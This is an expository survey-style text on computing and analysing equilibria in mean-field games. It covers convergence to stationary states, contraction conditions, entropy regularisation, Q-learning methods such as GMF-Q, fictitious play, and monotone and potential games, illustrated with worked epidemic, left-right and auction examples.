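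Here C and ν are positive constants. The first term is the remaining influence of the initial distribution, and the second is the influence of the approaching end, when agents no longer need to plan ahead. If ν = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound is below 1% of C from time 100 to time 900. The main conditions are that the cost of effort is strongly convex and that crowding makes a place less attractive. *Long time behaviour and turnpike solutions in mildly non-monotone mean field games* (2021) extends such results to games in which agents have a slight preference for company.

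Höfer (2026), in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods*, needs no such condition on crowding, but assumes that the game has a potential. This means that the cost of being at any given place is a derivative of a single function of the whole distribution. Höfer constructs a quantity L that changes over time according to

dL/dt = −ρQ

where ρ > 0 is the discount rate and Q is the mean squared speed of the population's net flow. L can never rise, and it cannot fall forever because it has a lower bound. The flow must therefore die out, and any distribution that the population keeps coming back to is a stationary equilibrium. If there is only one, the population converges to it. If there are several, the proof does not exclude a population that drifts between them ever more slowly.

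One of Höfer's applications is a game in which agents are penalized for being out of step with one another, like fireflies that try to flash together. When the penalty is small enough, the only stationary equilibrium is complete disorder, and every time-varying equilibrium converges to it.

The argument depends on discounting. With ρ = 0, L would stay constant, and a population could cycle without contradicting the equation. Cirant and Nurbekyan, in *The variational structure and time-periodic solutions for mean-field games systems* (2018), prove that some games without discounting do have equilibria that repeat forever. The agents in these games prefer to be near each other, and nothing in the rules is periodic. Cirant's earlier *On the existence of oscillating solutions in non-monotone Mean-Field Games* (2017) finds infinitely many families of equilibria in games of finite length, where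 solutions close to the constant one oscillate.

A population can also leave a stationary equilibrium after a small disturbance, as with the disease-free state in the epidemic. In Kato and Kobayashi's model, when the cells are spread evenly, every place is equally good and no cell gains by steering. An even spread is therefore an equilibrium however strong the incentive to gather, but it is unstable when that incentive exceeds a certain strength. In the slow run described above, the cells stayed almost evenly spread for a while before a group began to form.

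When there are several equilibria, we need to know which ones attract nearby populations. *The local Turnpike Property in Mean Field Control and Games* (2025) shows that solutions starting near a stable equilibrium stay close to it for most of the time, even if other equilibria exist. Neumann's *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games* (2020) proves that a simple learning rule for finite games converges locally, but only to equilibria in which agents do not randomise. The result therefore does not cover the lasting epidemic of the previous section, where agents do randomise.

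Some games have no steady state. A steady state is guaranteed to exist in continuous games with finitely many states, but Adlakha and colleagues also allow firms to grow without limit. If growth remains profitable, firms keep getting larger and the distribution of firm sizes never stops changing.

### When the path is the point

Even when a population does settle, what happens beforehand may matter most. In an evacuation, the stationary state is an empty building, which doesn't help a designer decide how wide the doors should be. Laurière and colleagues make the same point about a crowd heading for a destination, where a stationary solution gives the best policy against the final distribution but doesn't show how people moved to get there.

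Similarly, as the nervous system develops, one type of cell chases another, which moves away on contact, and the two keep migrating together. Kato and Kobayashi say that such patterns would require a different definition of equilibrium.

### Two close variants

In the average-reward or ergodic game, there is no discounting, and an agent facing a stationary μ maximises

J(π; μ) = lim (1/T) · E[r(s₀, a₀, μ) + r(s₁, a₁, μ) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁, μ)]

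as T goes to infinity. Any finite stretch at the beginning has no effect on this limit, so an agent could lose money for a million steps without lowering its average. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) starts from a version in which both the policy and the population may change with time. Because the problem does not depend on the starting point and is stationary, one can then restrict the search to policies that do not change.

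For a fixed μ, and if agents can get from any state to any other, the Bellman equation becomes

g + h(s) = max [r(s, a, μ) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) · h(s′)]

Here g is the best average reward per step, and h(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s than elsewhere. Adding the same number to every h(s) changes nothing, so only differences in h matter. The two equilibrium conditions stay the same. According to *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), Więcek and Altman proved that an equilibrium exists for a class of games with finitely many states and actions.

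The discounted-distribution game is the variant from the previous section that keeps a given starting point. Its agents respond to the weighted average

μ̄ = (1 − γ) · (μ₀ + γμ₁ + γ²μ₂ + …)

where μ₀ = m₀ and the later distributions result from everyone following π. Both rewards and transitions depend on μ̄ at every step. With γ = 0.9, the first ten distributions carry 65% of the weight. Laurière and colleagues give another interpretation: if each agent stops for good with probability 1 − γ at every step, μ̄ is the distribution of the places where agents stop.

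This works even if the population never settles. In the two-state example of the previous section, where the population alternates forever between a 60–40 and a 40–60 split, the discounted distribution with γ = 0.9 is a single split of about 50.5–49.5. As a drawback, agents respond to the average instead of the current crowd around them. A corridor that is packed for three steps and empty afterwards counts as slightly busy the whole time. The variant suits problems where overall coverage matters more than timing, and Laurière and colleagues mention its use for populations that explore a space.

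### Keeping time in the problem

Some recent work solves the time-varying game directly. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (Magnino, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents DEDA-FP, a method for games with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps. In each round, it uses deep reinforcement learning to find a best response to the population's average behaviour so far. A second neural network then learns the updated average policy, with time as one of its inputs. A third network, a normalizing flow, learns the population's distribution at each time. It can generate sample agents and compute the population density at any point.

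The main gain from a time-varying solution is that it describes the population's whole path. In one test, agents start in a corner of a building with four connected rooms and earn more where it is less crowded. They end up evenly spread, so the stationary solution is trivial, and how they fill the rooms is more interesting. DEDA-FP's learned density also helps, because the reward depends on the exact density at an agent's position. Two simpler versions of the method have to estimate that density by blurring the positions of simulated agents, which slightly changes the game. DEDA-FP also generated 5,000 sample paths more than ten times faster than these versions. All three versions are time-varying, so the speedup comes from the normalizing flow.

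The drawback is that the networks have to learn a policy and a distribution for every step, and the games described in the main tests last only 10 or 20 steps. In one of them, the policy became inconsistent at late steps in places that few agents reached. The researchers consider this harmless for that reason, but it shows how sparse the data become when every step needs its own policy. They could also only approximate exploitability.

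Their convergence theorem bounds exploitability by a sum of error terms. One term multiplies the best-response error in each round i by i, then averages the results over all rounds. If that error stayed at 0.01, this term would be about 0.5 after 100 rounds and would keep growing. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only if the best-response error shrinks faster than 1/i, which the researchers do not prove for neural networks.

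## Repeated best response, and the smoothing that makes it converge

The simplest algorithm for finding a stationary equilibrium starts with a guess for the distribution and repeats three steps. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, adapt them from the founding papers of the field:

1. Hold μ fixed and solve the induced decision problem, for example by iterating the Bellman equation.
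2. Let the whole population follow the resulting policy π and compute the new distribution.
3. Use the new distribution as μ, and repeat until it stops changing.

Step 2 has two versions. In the full update, the population follows π until its distribution settles, so the new distribution is M(π). In the one-step update, the population follows π for a single step, so the new distribution is Γ(μ, π). In either version, a distribution that the loop leaves unchanged is stationary under a policy that is optimal against it, so the two form an equilibrium. It remains to show that the loop converges to such a distribution.

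### Banach's theorem

The usual proof treats one round of the loop as a map F from distributions to distributions. F is a contraction if there is a number κ < 1 such that

‖F(μ) − F(ν)‖ ≤ κ · ‖μ − ν‖ for all μ and ν

where ‖μ − ν‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of fractions. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that a contraction of the set of distributions into itself has exactly one fixed point μ∗, and that repeating F leads to it from any start. After k rounds, the distance to μ∗ is at most κ^k times the initial distance. With κ = 0.8, for example, 21 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 100.

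F has at most one fixed point, because applying F to two different fixed points would leave the distance between them unchanged, while a contraction must shrink it. The loop converges because each move is at most κ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the remaining moves shrinks to zero.

One way to check the condition for a game is to bound each half of the loop separately. Suppose a change in μ changes the best response by at most c₁ times as much, and a change in the policy changes the resulting distribution by at most c₂ times as much (c₁ and c₂ are called Lipschitz constants). One round of the loop then multiplies distances by at most c₁ · c₂, so c₁ · c₂ < 1 is enough. For example, if agents react strongly to the crowd (c₁ = 2) but their policies have little effect on where they end up (c₂ = 0.3), κ is 0.6 and the loop converges.

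In the one-step update, the new distribution also depends directly on the old one. If d₃ is the Lipschitz constant of this dependence, the condition of Guo and colleagues is

d₁ · d₂ + d₃ < 1

where d₁ and d₂ play the roles of c₁ and c₂.

### The loop on the epidemic

In the epidemic example, the best response switches from full activity (u = 1) to complete isolation (u = 0) once more than 10.6% of the population is infected.

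Suppose the first guess is 50% infected. The best response is isolation, and under the full update the disease dies out. With nobody infected, the best response is full activity. That policy has two stationary distributions, 0% and 80% infected, and the loop stops if the next guess is 0%. In practice this rarely happens, because a program that finds the stationary distribution by applying Γ a hundred times doesn't reach exactly 0% under isolation. Starting from 80%, it still has about 0.002% infected, which is enough to start a new epidemic under full activity. The next guess is then 80%, the best response is isolation again, and the loop alternates between 0% and 80% forever.

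The one-step update also cycles, but with smaller swings. Isolation lowers the infected share by a tenth per round until it drops below 10.6%. One round of full activity then raises it by about a third, and the decline starts again. The share ends up moving between 9.5% and 14.2%. The distribution therefore stays near that of the lasting-epidemic equilibrium, but the policy does not stay near the equilibrium policy, because it is always either complete isolation or full activity.

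Agents are fully active in roughly a quarter of the rounds, close to the equilibrium's mean activity of 0.224. This suggests averaging over rounds as a fix, which the next section covers.

### Why finite games jump

*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an even simpler example of the cycle. All agents start in the same place and choose left or right, and each loses an amount equal to the share of agents on its side. The only stable outcome is an even split. But if the guess is 60% left, the best response is for everyone to go right. The best response to that is for everyone to go left, and the loop alternates between the two from then on.

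They also prove that the difficulty is general. If the rule for choosing among optimal policies can produce only finitely many policies, then F is either constant or not Lipschitz, in which case no κ exists. This applies to rules that pick one best action in each state and to rules that split the probability equally among tied actions.

Finitely many policies produce finitely many distributions, so any two different distributions are at least some positive distance d apart. Suppose two guesses lead to different distributions. As we move gradually from one guess to the other, the resulting distribution must change somewhere, and any change is a jump of at least d. There are therefore guesses arbitrarily close together whose resulting distributions are at least d apart.

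Cui and Koeppl prove this for games with a fixed number of steps. Magnino and colleagues reach the same conclusion for stationary games because, as noted earlier, a best response that is unique and continuous in μ must be constant. This makes the contractive game in their test collection trivial. Agents choose between two places, losing up to α in reward per step to crowding and C each time they switch. If C is greater than α/(1 − γ), switching can never increase an agent's total discounted reward, so everybody always stays. Random resets spread the population evenly, and the loop finds the equilibrium in one round.

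The plain loop can still converge when a game is not contractive, as Cui and Koeppl point out. If one policy is strictly better than all others at the equilibrium, small changes in μ don't alter which policy is best. The full update then goes from any nearby guess exactly to the equilibrium, provided the policy has only one stationary distribution. This helps explain why the loop reached an average exploitability below 0.001 in two families of random games that Magnino and colleagues tested. The loop has trouble when agents have to randomise in equilibrium, as in the lasting epidemic and the left–right game, because agents are then indifferent and the best response jumps exactly at the equilibrium.

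### Making the best response smooth

Entropy regularisation removes the jump by paying agents to randomise. At each step, an agent in state s receives a bonus of τ · H, where

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

is the entropy of its action probabilities. H is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log |A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. The weight τ > 0 is called the temperature.

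With this bonus there is always exactly one optimal policy, the softmax

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The Q-function now includes future bonuses, and its Bellman equation replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth version of it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a, μ) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) · τ · log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/τ)

The smooth version exceeds the true maximum by at most τ · log |A|.

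If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, an agent with τ = 0.1 takes it 73% of the time, and an agent with τ = 0.01 takes it more than 99.9% of the time. As the advantage shrinks to zero and changes sign, the probability passes smoothly through 50%. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* shows that if no Q-value changes by more than Δ, the action probabilities in a state change by at most Δ/τ in total. If L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q as a function of μ, the best response therefore has Lipschitz constant c₁ = L_Q/τ, and a high enough temperature makes c₁ · c₂ less than 1.

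In the left–right game, if p is the share of agents who go left, the smoothed loop is

p ← 1 / (1 + exp((2p − 1)/τ))

The slope of the smoothed best response is never steeper than 1/(2τ), so the map is a contraction when τ > ½. If everyone starts on the left and τ = 1, the share on the left goes from 100% to 27%, 61%, 44% and 53%, approaching 50%. With τ = 0.1, the share still flips between almost 0% and almost 100%.

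Cui and Koeppl prove that this works for every finite game with a fixed number of steps whose rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in μ. Their threshold is

τ > ½ · |A| · (|A| − 1) · K_Q · K_Ψ

where K_Q and K_Ψ are the Lipschitz constants of the Q-function and of the distributions that a policy produces. In the left–right game this requires τ > 1, twice what is really needed. With five actions, the first factors alone multiply the threshold by 10. They prove the same for a second method, which computes ordinary Q-values without any bonus and applies the softmax only at the end.

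### What the smoothing costs

The loop now converges to the equilibrium of a different game, in which agents like to randomise. To see how much this matters, hold μ fixed and let π∗ be the best policy without the bonus and π_τ the best policy with it. The total bonus lies between 0 and B = τ · log |A| / (1 − γ), because each step pays at most τ · log |A|. Then:

- The reward of π∗ without the bonus is at most its reward with the bonus.
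- This is at most the reward of π_τ with the bonus, because π_τ is optimal there.
- That in turn is at most the reward of π_τ without the bonus, plus B.

An agent therefore loses at most B by using π_τ instead of π∗. This holds for any μ, including the one at the smoothed equilibrium, so the exploitability of that equilibrium in the original game is at most B. With τ = 0.1, five actions and γ = 0.9, B is 0.1 × 1.61/0.1, or about 1.6.

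The epidemic has five actions and γ = 0.9, so it shows how the bound compares with the real cost. Solving the smoothed equations for the equilibrium with a lasting epidemic gives these values:

| τ | Infected share | Exploitability | Bound | Full update | One-step update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 0 | 0 | cycles | cycles |
| 0.1 | 13.0% | 0.5 | 1.6 | cycles | converges |
| 1 | 31.7% | 5.2 | 16.1 | cycles | converges |
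| 1.4 | 37.3% | 6.6 | 22.5 | converges | converges |

At τ = 0.1, susceptible agents isolate completely 49% of the time and are fully active 4% of the time. The actual exploitability is less than a third of the bound. The full update still swings between about 0% and 80% infected because the policy, though it no longer jumps, still changes steeply with μ. It settles only at τ ≈ 1.4, where the epidemic is much larger than in the true equilibrium. The one-step update needs far less smoothing because it moves the population only a little in each round. At τ = 0.1, it reaches the smoothed equilibrium from any positive infected share, and near the end each round removes about 40% of the remaining error.

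So the choice of update can matter more than the temperature. The table also shows that the loop can converge without being a contraction. Zero infection is stationary under every policy, so it is a second fixed point of the one-step update at any temperature, but a contraction has only one. In the condition d₁ · d₂ + d₃ < 1, smoothing reduces d₁ but not d₃, the direct influence of the old distribution on the new one.

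The loop generally converges when the temperature τ is high, but the answer is more accurate when τ is low. Cui and Koeppl prove that as τ goes to zero, the smoothed equilibria become approximate equilibria of the original game with many players. No theorem guarantees that a single temperature gives both convergence and accuracy, but Cui and Koeppl report that in practice they could often find one that did.

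Cui and Koeppl also propose a way around the conflict. They penalise departures from a reference policy q by subtracting τ · log(π(a | s)/q(a | s)) from the reward. With a uniform q this is ordinary entropy regularisation. At a high temperature the solution stays close to q, so it cannot be much worse than q, and the loop is sure to converge. They then use the solution as the new reference policy and solve again. Each repetition can move the policy a little closer to an equilibrium while the temperature stays high. They describe this as a descent on exploitability, but their guarantee only limits how much worse a solution can be than its reference policy, so a given repetition may not improve the policy.

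### Learning inside the loop

The loop so far assumes that P and r are known. Guo and colleagues showed in 2019 how to run it with reinforcement learning. Their method, GMF-Q, needs a simulator that accepts any population distribution as input and returns a sampled next state, a reward and the next distribution. Because rewards in their games can depend on what other agents do as well as where they are, the method tracks the joint distribution of states and actions, which they write as L. Each round has four steps:

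1. Hold L fixed and run Q-learning for a set number of steps to estimate the Q-function.
2. Turn the estimates into a policy with a softmax whose temperature is 1/c.
3. Ask the simulator for the next distribution when everyone follows this policy.
4. Replace that distribution by the nearest one in a finite list, called an ε-net, which has a member within distance ε of every possible distribution.

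The algorithm uses a softmax because its value estimates are noisy. If two actions are both worth exactly 1, a best-response rule that splits ties equally picks each with probability one half. If an estimation error lowers one of the values to 0.999, the rule never picks that action. A tiny error in step 1 can therefore cause a large change in the population's distribution in step 3.

Guo and colleagues use the ε-net to prove that the softmax stays close to the true best response, which requires the best action to be clearly better than the next best. Among infinitely many distributions this gap can be arbitrarily small, but the net is finite, so it has a smallest gap φ. They set c = log(1/ε)/φ. With ε = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, c is about 46, and an action that is worse by 0.1 is only 1% as likely as the best one.

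Under the paper's assumptions, the final distribution is within a constant times ε of the equilibrium with high probability. However, for the step sizes in the paper's experiment, the bound on the number of samples grows roughly as the 5.6th power of the number of rounds.

The experiment is a repeated auction for advertising space. An advertiser's state is its remaining budget and its action is its bid, each with ten possible values. In every round, five advertisers compete for a slot, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the model as later described in *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2020), an advertiser that bids at least as much as 70% of the population beats its four rivals with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The winner earns the value of the clicks, which it does not know in advance, minus the price. It also pays a penalty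 of 1.2 times any amount by which the price exceeds its budget. After each round, advertisers below the maximum budget receive one more unit of budget with probability one half.

With c = 4 and γ = 0.8, GMF-Q settled after about ten rounds. A version that always chose the best action kept fluctuating, even with 10,000 Q-learning steps per round. To measure accuracy, Guo and colleagues compared the learned Q-table with one from a version of the algorithm that is given P and r. The relative difference fell from 21% with 1,000 steps per round to 10.3% with 5,000, but only to 9.9% with 10,000. In a game with 20 players, the learned policy had an error of 0.065, compared with 0.220 for independent learners that ignore each other. This error is a normalised measure of how much players could gain by deviating.

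The 2020 paper shows that the inner solver can be any single-agent method with a known sample requirement. One version uses TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It performed about as well as Q-learning in a game where firms' production decisions set the market price.

The convergence theorem of 2019 assumes that d₁ · d₂ + d₃ < 1 for the exact best response, before any smoothing. The result of Cui and Koeppl implies that, with finitely many actions, the usual ways of choosing a best response satisfy this only if that response hardly depends on the crowd. The theorem therefore does not explain why the experiment succeeded. The main reason was probably the softmax with c = 4, which is much less sharp than the one in the proof.

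### Deriving the contraction from the game

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, similarly object to assuming that the loop is a contraction. They argue that this is hard to determine, so a theorem should prove it from properties of the game. Their earlier work did so for continuous actions, but it had to assume that the quantity an agent optimises is strongly convex in its action. With regularisation, they no longer need this assumption.

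They first let each agent choose a probability distribution u over actions instead of a single action, which turns a finite set of options into a continuous one. They then subtract from the reward a function Ω(u) that is ρ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature ρ. Negative entropy is the standard example.

In a given state, the agent now maximises Σ u(a) · Q(s, a) − Ω(u). Because Ω is curved, this expression has a single peak, and a more sharply curved Ω makes the peak harder to move. A general theorem on convex functions says that if Q changes by Δ, the best u moves by at most Δ/ρ. The rest needs only Lipschitz bounds on r and P, with constants L and K:

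- A small change in μ changes r and P by a limited amount.
- The optimal Q-function of a discounted problem then also changes by a limited amount.
- The best response changes by at most 1/ρ times as much.
- The population's next distribution changes by a limited amount in turn.

Multiplying the constants gives a contraction condition that one can check from γ, K, L and ρ. The learning algorithm has the same two layers as GMF-Q, but its inner layer is fitted Q-learning, which fits a function to many sampled Bellman targets at once instead of correcting one table entry at a time. Errors in the inner layer don't build up, because each later round of the loop shrinks their effect.

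Anahtarci and colleagues also use a finite Lipschitz constant for Ω and state that strong convexity guarantees one. But negative entropy, their main example, has no such constant, since its slope becomes infinite as an action's probability goes to zero. The problem looks repairable, because a softmax of bounded Q-values keeps every action's probability above a fixed positive number.

### The average-reward theorem of 2026

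All these conditions get harder to meet as γ approaches 1, because a small change in the crowd then affects rewards over a longer future. The average-reward game has no discounting, so the October 2026 paper *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* instead derives the contraction from randomness in the transitions.

Its first assumption is that P and r are Lipschitz in the state, the action and the distribution, with constants K and L. The second is called minorization. There must be fixed non-negative numbers ν(s′), with sum ε > 0, such that

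P(s′ | s, a, μ) ≥ ν(s′) for all s, a and μ

This means that at every step, with probability ε, the next state is drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the agent's state or action. If ε = 0.2, the agent in effect restarts every five steps on average, so the distant future matters less, much as it does under discounting.

Since only differences between values matter in an average-reward problem, the paper compares two Q-functions with the span seminorm instead of the usual distance:

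sp(h) = max h − min h

Adding a constant to every value leaves the span unchanged, so 3, 5 and 10 have a span of 7, and so do 103, 105 and 110. The constant doesn't change the softmax probabilities either, so using the span discards nothing that affects behaviour. One Bellman update multiplies the span of the difference between two Q-functions by at most 1 − ε. This is because the common lottery adds the same amount to every entry of the difference, which doesn't change its span, and the remaining transitions have a total probability of only 1 − ε.

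For the loop with the one-step update, the paper proves that ‖F(μ) − F(μ′)‖ ≤ C · ‖μ − μ′‖, with

C = K + K · C_Q/(2τ) + (1 − ε), where C_Q = (2L/ε) · (1 + K/ε)

The first term comes from the effect of the crowd on the transition probabilities, and the second from its effect on the policy. The last is the share of the original difference that survives one step under identical rules. Only the second term contains τ. C is less than 1 if K < ε and

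τ > K · L · (ε + K) / (ε² · (ε − K))

There is then exactly one equilibrium distribution, and after k rounds the distance to it is at most C^k times the initial distance.

The condition K < ε is hard to meet, and smoothing, however strong, cannot replace it. The epidemic is far from meeting it, with K at least 1.8 and ε equal to 0.1, because an isolated susceptible agent is certain to stay healthy while an infected one recovers with probability only 0.1.

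The paper also replaces the exact calculations with samples from a simulator. After n updates of every state-action pair, the mean squared error of its version of Q-learning is at most proportional to 1/n, and this bound does not depend on the temperature. With a fixed number of samples per round, the loop approaches the equilibrium and then fluctuates at a distance from it set by the sampling noise. The error keeps shrinking geometrically if the number of samples grows geometrically from round to round.

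In the numerical example, users of a communication network choose between a reliable, expensive route and a cheap, less reliable one. Congestion is the share of users with a bad connection. Here K = 0.2, L = 1 and ε = 0.68, so the temperature τ must exceed 0.79. With τ = 2, C is 0.71. The exact loop converges in 20 rounds to 23.8% congestion. The sampled version stops improving about 0.04 from the equilibrium with 100 samples per state-action pair per round, 0.012 with 1,000, and 0.0037 with 10,000, as the theory predicts.

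This example tests the effect of sampling noise well, but not the effect of smoothing. Congestion lowers the chance of a good connection and the reward equally for both routes and both states, so it never changes which route is better, and the loop would converge without an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the cheap route is the best choice in both states at every level of congestion, each round cuts the error to a quarter, and the equilibrium congestion is 29.3%. At τ = 2, users take the cheap route only 52 to 53% of the time, and the entropy bonus makes up about 1.38 of their optimal reward of 1.71 per step.

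## Averaging past play

In the epidemic, the plain loop swings between 0% and 80% infected because each round replaces the old guess entirely with the latest response. Damped iteration moves only part of the way:

μₖ = (1 − βₖ) · μₖ₋₁ + βₖ · M(BR(μₖ₋₁))

Here μₖ is the guess after k rounds, and βₖ is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the plain loop with the full update.

A small constant weight is enough for convergence if the best response is smooth. In the left–right game with an entropy bonus, the plain loop failed at a temperature of τ = 0.1, where the slope of the smoothed best response lies between −5 and 0. With a weight of β = 0.2, the slope of the damped map is 0.8 plus 0.2 times that slope, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The damped map is therefore a contraction with κ = 0.8 at the same temperature.

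If the best response jumps, a constant weight only makes the swings smaller. With β = 0.1, the infected share in the epidemic eventually swings between about 9.5% and 17.5%, and with β = 0.01 between about 10.5% and 11.3%. For the iteration to converge, the weight has to shrink from round to round.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play sets βₖ = 1/(k + 1), which makes μₖ the plain average of the initial guess and all k responses. George Brown introduced the method for two-player games in 1951. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015) applied it to mean-field games in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*. They illustrate it with commuters who forecast traffic from past days, choose their best route, and update the forecast after seeing the actual traffic.

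Suppose the first guess in the epidemic is 20% infected. The best response is isolation, under which the disease dies out, so the new average is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. This is below the threshold of 10.6%, so the next best response is full activity. Taking 80% as the stationary infected share under full activity, the average rises to (0.2 + 0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.333. Over the first ten rounds, the average is

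0.1, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2, 0.167, 0.143, 0.125, 0.111, 0.1, 0.164

Each round of full activity pushes the average up by about 0.7/(k + 1), and a run of isolation rounds then brings it back down. The swings therefore shrink roughly as 1/k, and after 100 rounds the average stays within about 0.7 percentage points of 10.6%.

The best responses never stop switching between isolation and full activity, with full activity in about 13% of rounds. Guo and Laurière therefore treat the averaged distribution as the method's main output and warn against using the last best response.

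### Building the average policy

An equilibrium also needs a policy that reproduces the averaged distribution. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, build one from the policies played, weighting each by how many agents used it in a given state:

π̄(a | s) = Σ μᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a | s) / Σ μᵢ(s)

The sums run over the rounds i. Suppose a state held 10% of the population in a round when the policy was to go left, and 30% in a round when the policy was to go right. The average policy then goes left in that state a quarter of the time.

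This weighting is equivalent to averaging the shares z(s, a) = μ(s) · π(a | s) from the existence proof. When P does not depend on μ, the stationarity condition is linear in z, so an average of solutions is also a solution. The average policy therefore leaves the averaged distribution unchanged. Perrin and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for games with a fixed number of steps.

In the epidemic, P does depend on μ, and the formula fails badly. Only 20% of agents are susceptible in a round of full activity, compared with everyone in a round of isolation. The average policy therefore has a mean activity of

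0.13 × 0.2 / (0.13 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 1) ≈ 0.03

The disease survives only if mean activity is above 0.2, so it dies out under this policy. The exploitability is about 9.7, almost as high as under complete isolation, even though the averaged distribution is nearly exact. An unweighted average of the policies, with an activity of 0.13, would also end the epidemic. Recovering the equilibrium policy requires finding one that keeps 10.6% of the population infected and uses only actions that are optimal at that level. This gives the mean activity of 0.224 found earlier.

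### Monotonicity

The epidemic has a single threshold, so the average has only one place to settle. With many states, averages can cycle too, and convergence proofs need an assumption about the game. The most common one is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. It usually applies to a separable reward, r(s, a, μ) = f(s, a) + g(s, μ), in which only g depends on the crowd. The game is monotone if, for all distributions μ and μ′,

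Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s)) · (g(s, μ) − g(s, μ′)) ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all states. It is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever μ and μ′ differ. On balance, states that gain agents must become less rewarding. If g(s, μ) = −μ(s), for example, the sum is −Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s))², which is negative. If agents like company and g(s, μ) = μ(s), the sign is reversed.

Monotonicity also requires that crowding hurt agents mainly where it occurs. Suppose there are two places, and each agent's reward falls by the share of agents at its own place plus c times the share at the other. The game is monotone only if c is at most 1. If c is larger, agents are hurt more by crowding at the other place than at their own, so they tend to gather in one place.

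Strict monotonicity gives a game with a fixed number of steps at most one equilibrium path. To see this, suppose that (π, μ) and (π′, μ′) are both equilibria from the same initial distribution, where μ and μ′ now stand for whole paths. Since each policy is optimal against its own path,

J(π; μ) − J(π′; μ) ≥ 0 and J(π′; μ′) − J(π; μ′) ≥ 0

If P does not depend on μ, an agent following π is in state s at step t with probability μₜ(s), whatever the rest of the population does. Adding the two inequalities cancels every term containing f and leaves

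Σₜ Σₛ (μₜ(s) − μ′ₜ(s)) · (g(s, μₜ) − g(s, μ′ₜ)) ≥ 0

Strict monotonicity makes this sum negative unless the two paths are the same. Several policies may still produce that path if some actions are tied.

The proof also works for average-reward stationary games in which agents can get from any state to any other, because the starting state then does not affect the average reward. It does not work for discounted stationary games, because agents start from μ in one equilibrium and from μ′ in the other, and an agent that changes its policy needs time to reach the new distribution.

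Uniqueness can fail in such a game. Suppose agents repeat a four-step cycle, with the population spread evenly over the four steps. At the first step, an agent chooses when to visit an office. It can go at the second step and receive a bonus of 0.4 when it makes the choice, or it can delay the visit, which then takes up both the third and fourth steps. Each step at the office lowers the agent's reward by 8 times the share of the population there, and γ = 0.5.

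- If everyone goes early, a quarter of the population is at the office, and a step there costs 2. Going early is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6 per cycle, and waiting is worth −(0.25 + 0.125) × 2 = −0.75, so going early is best.
- If everyone waits, half the population is there, and a step costs 4. Going early is now worth −1.6 and waiting −1.5, so waiting is best.

Both are equilibria, even though agents never like crowds. When the office is more crowded, impatient agents find it more attractive to postpone their visit, and postponing makes the office more crowded. Adding a tiny crowding penalty in every state makes the game strictly monotone without removing either equilibrium.

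### Why exploitability falls

Perrin and colleagues analyse fictitious play in continuous time, where the average moves smoothly towards the current best response at a speed proportional to 1/t. Here t measures how long the learning has gone on, not the steps of the game. If φ is the exploitability of the average policy, they show that

dφ/dt = −φ/t + t · Σₙ Σₛ (dμ̄ₙ(s)/dt) · (dg(s, μ̄ₙ)/dt)

where n runs over the steps of the game.

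The first term would be present even if rewards stayed fixed. As the average policy moves towards the best response, the gap between their rewards shrinks in proportion. The second term comes from rewards changing as the population shifts. Monotonicity makes it zero or negative, because states become less rewarding as they gain agents. Exploitability therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t. If learning starts at t = 1, exploitability at t = 100 is at most 1% of its starting value.

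The theorem covers monotone games that have a fixed number of steps and whose transitions do not depend on μ. The paper's discounted version uses the discounted-distribution game, in which every agent starts from a given point. The same calculation works for average-reward stationary games, because the average reward is linear in the shares z, but it does not carry over directly to the discounted stationary game.

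Programs update in discrete steps, for which Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a rate of 1/√k. In their tests with exact best responses, exploitability fell at about 1/k. According to *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching*, a 2025 paper on continuous games, later work proved a rate of k^(−p) for the weight βₖ = p/(k + p), first for potential games and then more generally. Setting p above 1 gives recent responses more weight, but this cannot speed up convergence in every game. In the left–right game without smoothing, each response moves the average by about βₖ/2, so the average's distance from the even split still shrinks only as 1/k.

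### Potential games

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's convergence proof assumes that the game has a potential F(μ) with derivative g(s, μ), as in Höfer's result on long-run behaviour, and does not need monotonicity. The test for a potential is whether an extra agent at x affects the reward at y exactly as much as an extra agent at y affects the reward at x.

Neither condition implies the other. A game in which agents prefer crowded states, with g(s, μ) = μ(s), has the potential F(μ) = ½ Σ μ(s)² but is not monotone. Rock-paper-scissors played within a population is monotone, since the sum in the definition is always zero. It has no potential because the actions' effects on each other's payoffs are not symmetric. More rock players raise the payoff to paper, but more paper players lower the payoff to rock. A potential game is monotone exactly when F is concave.

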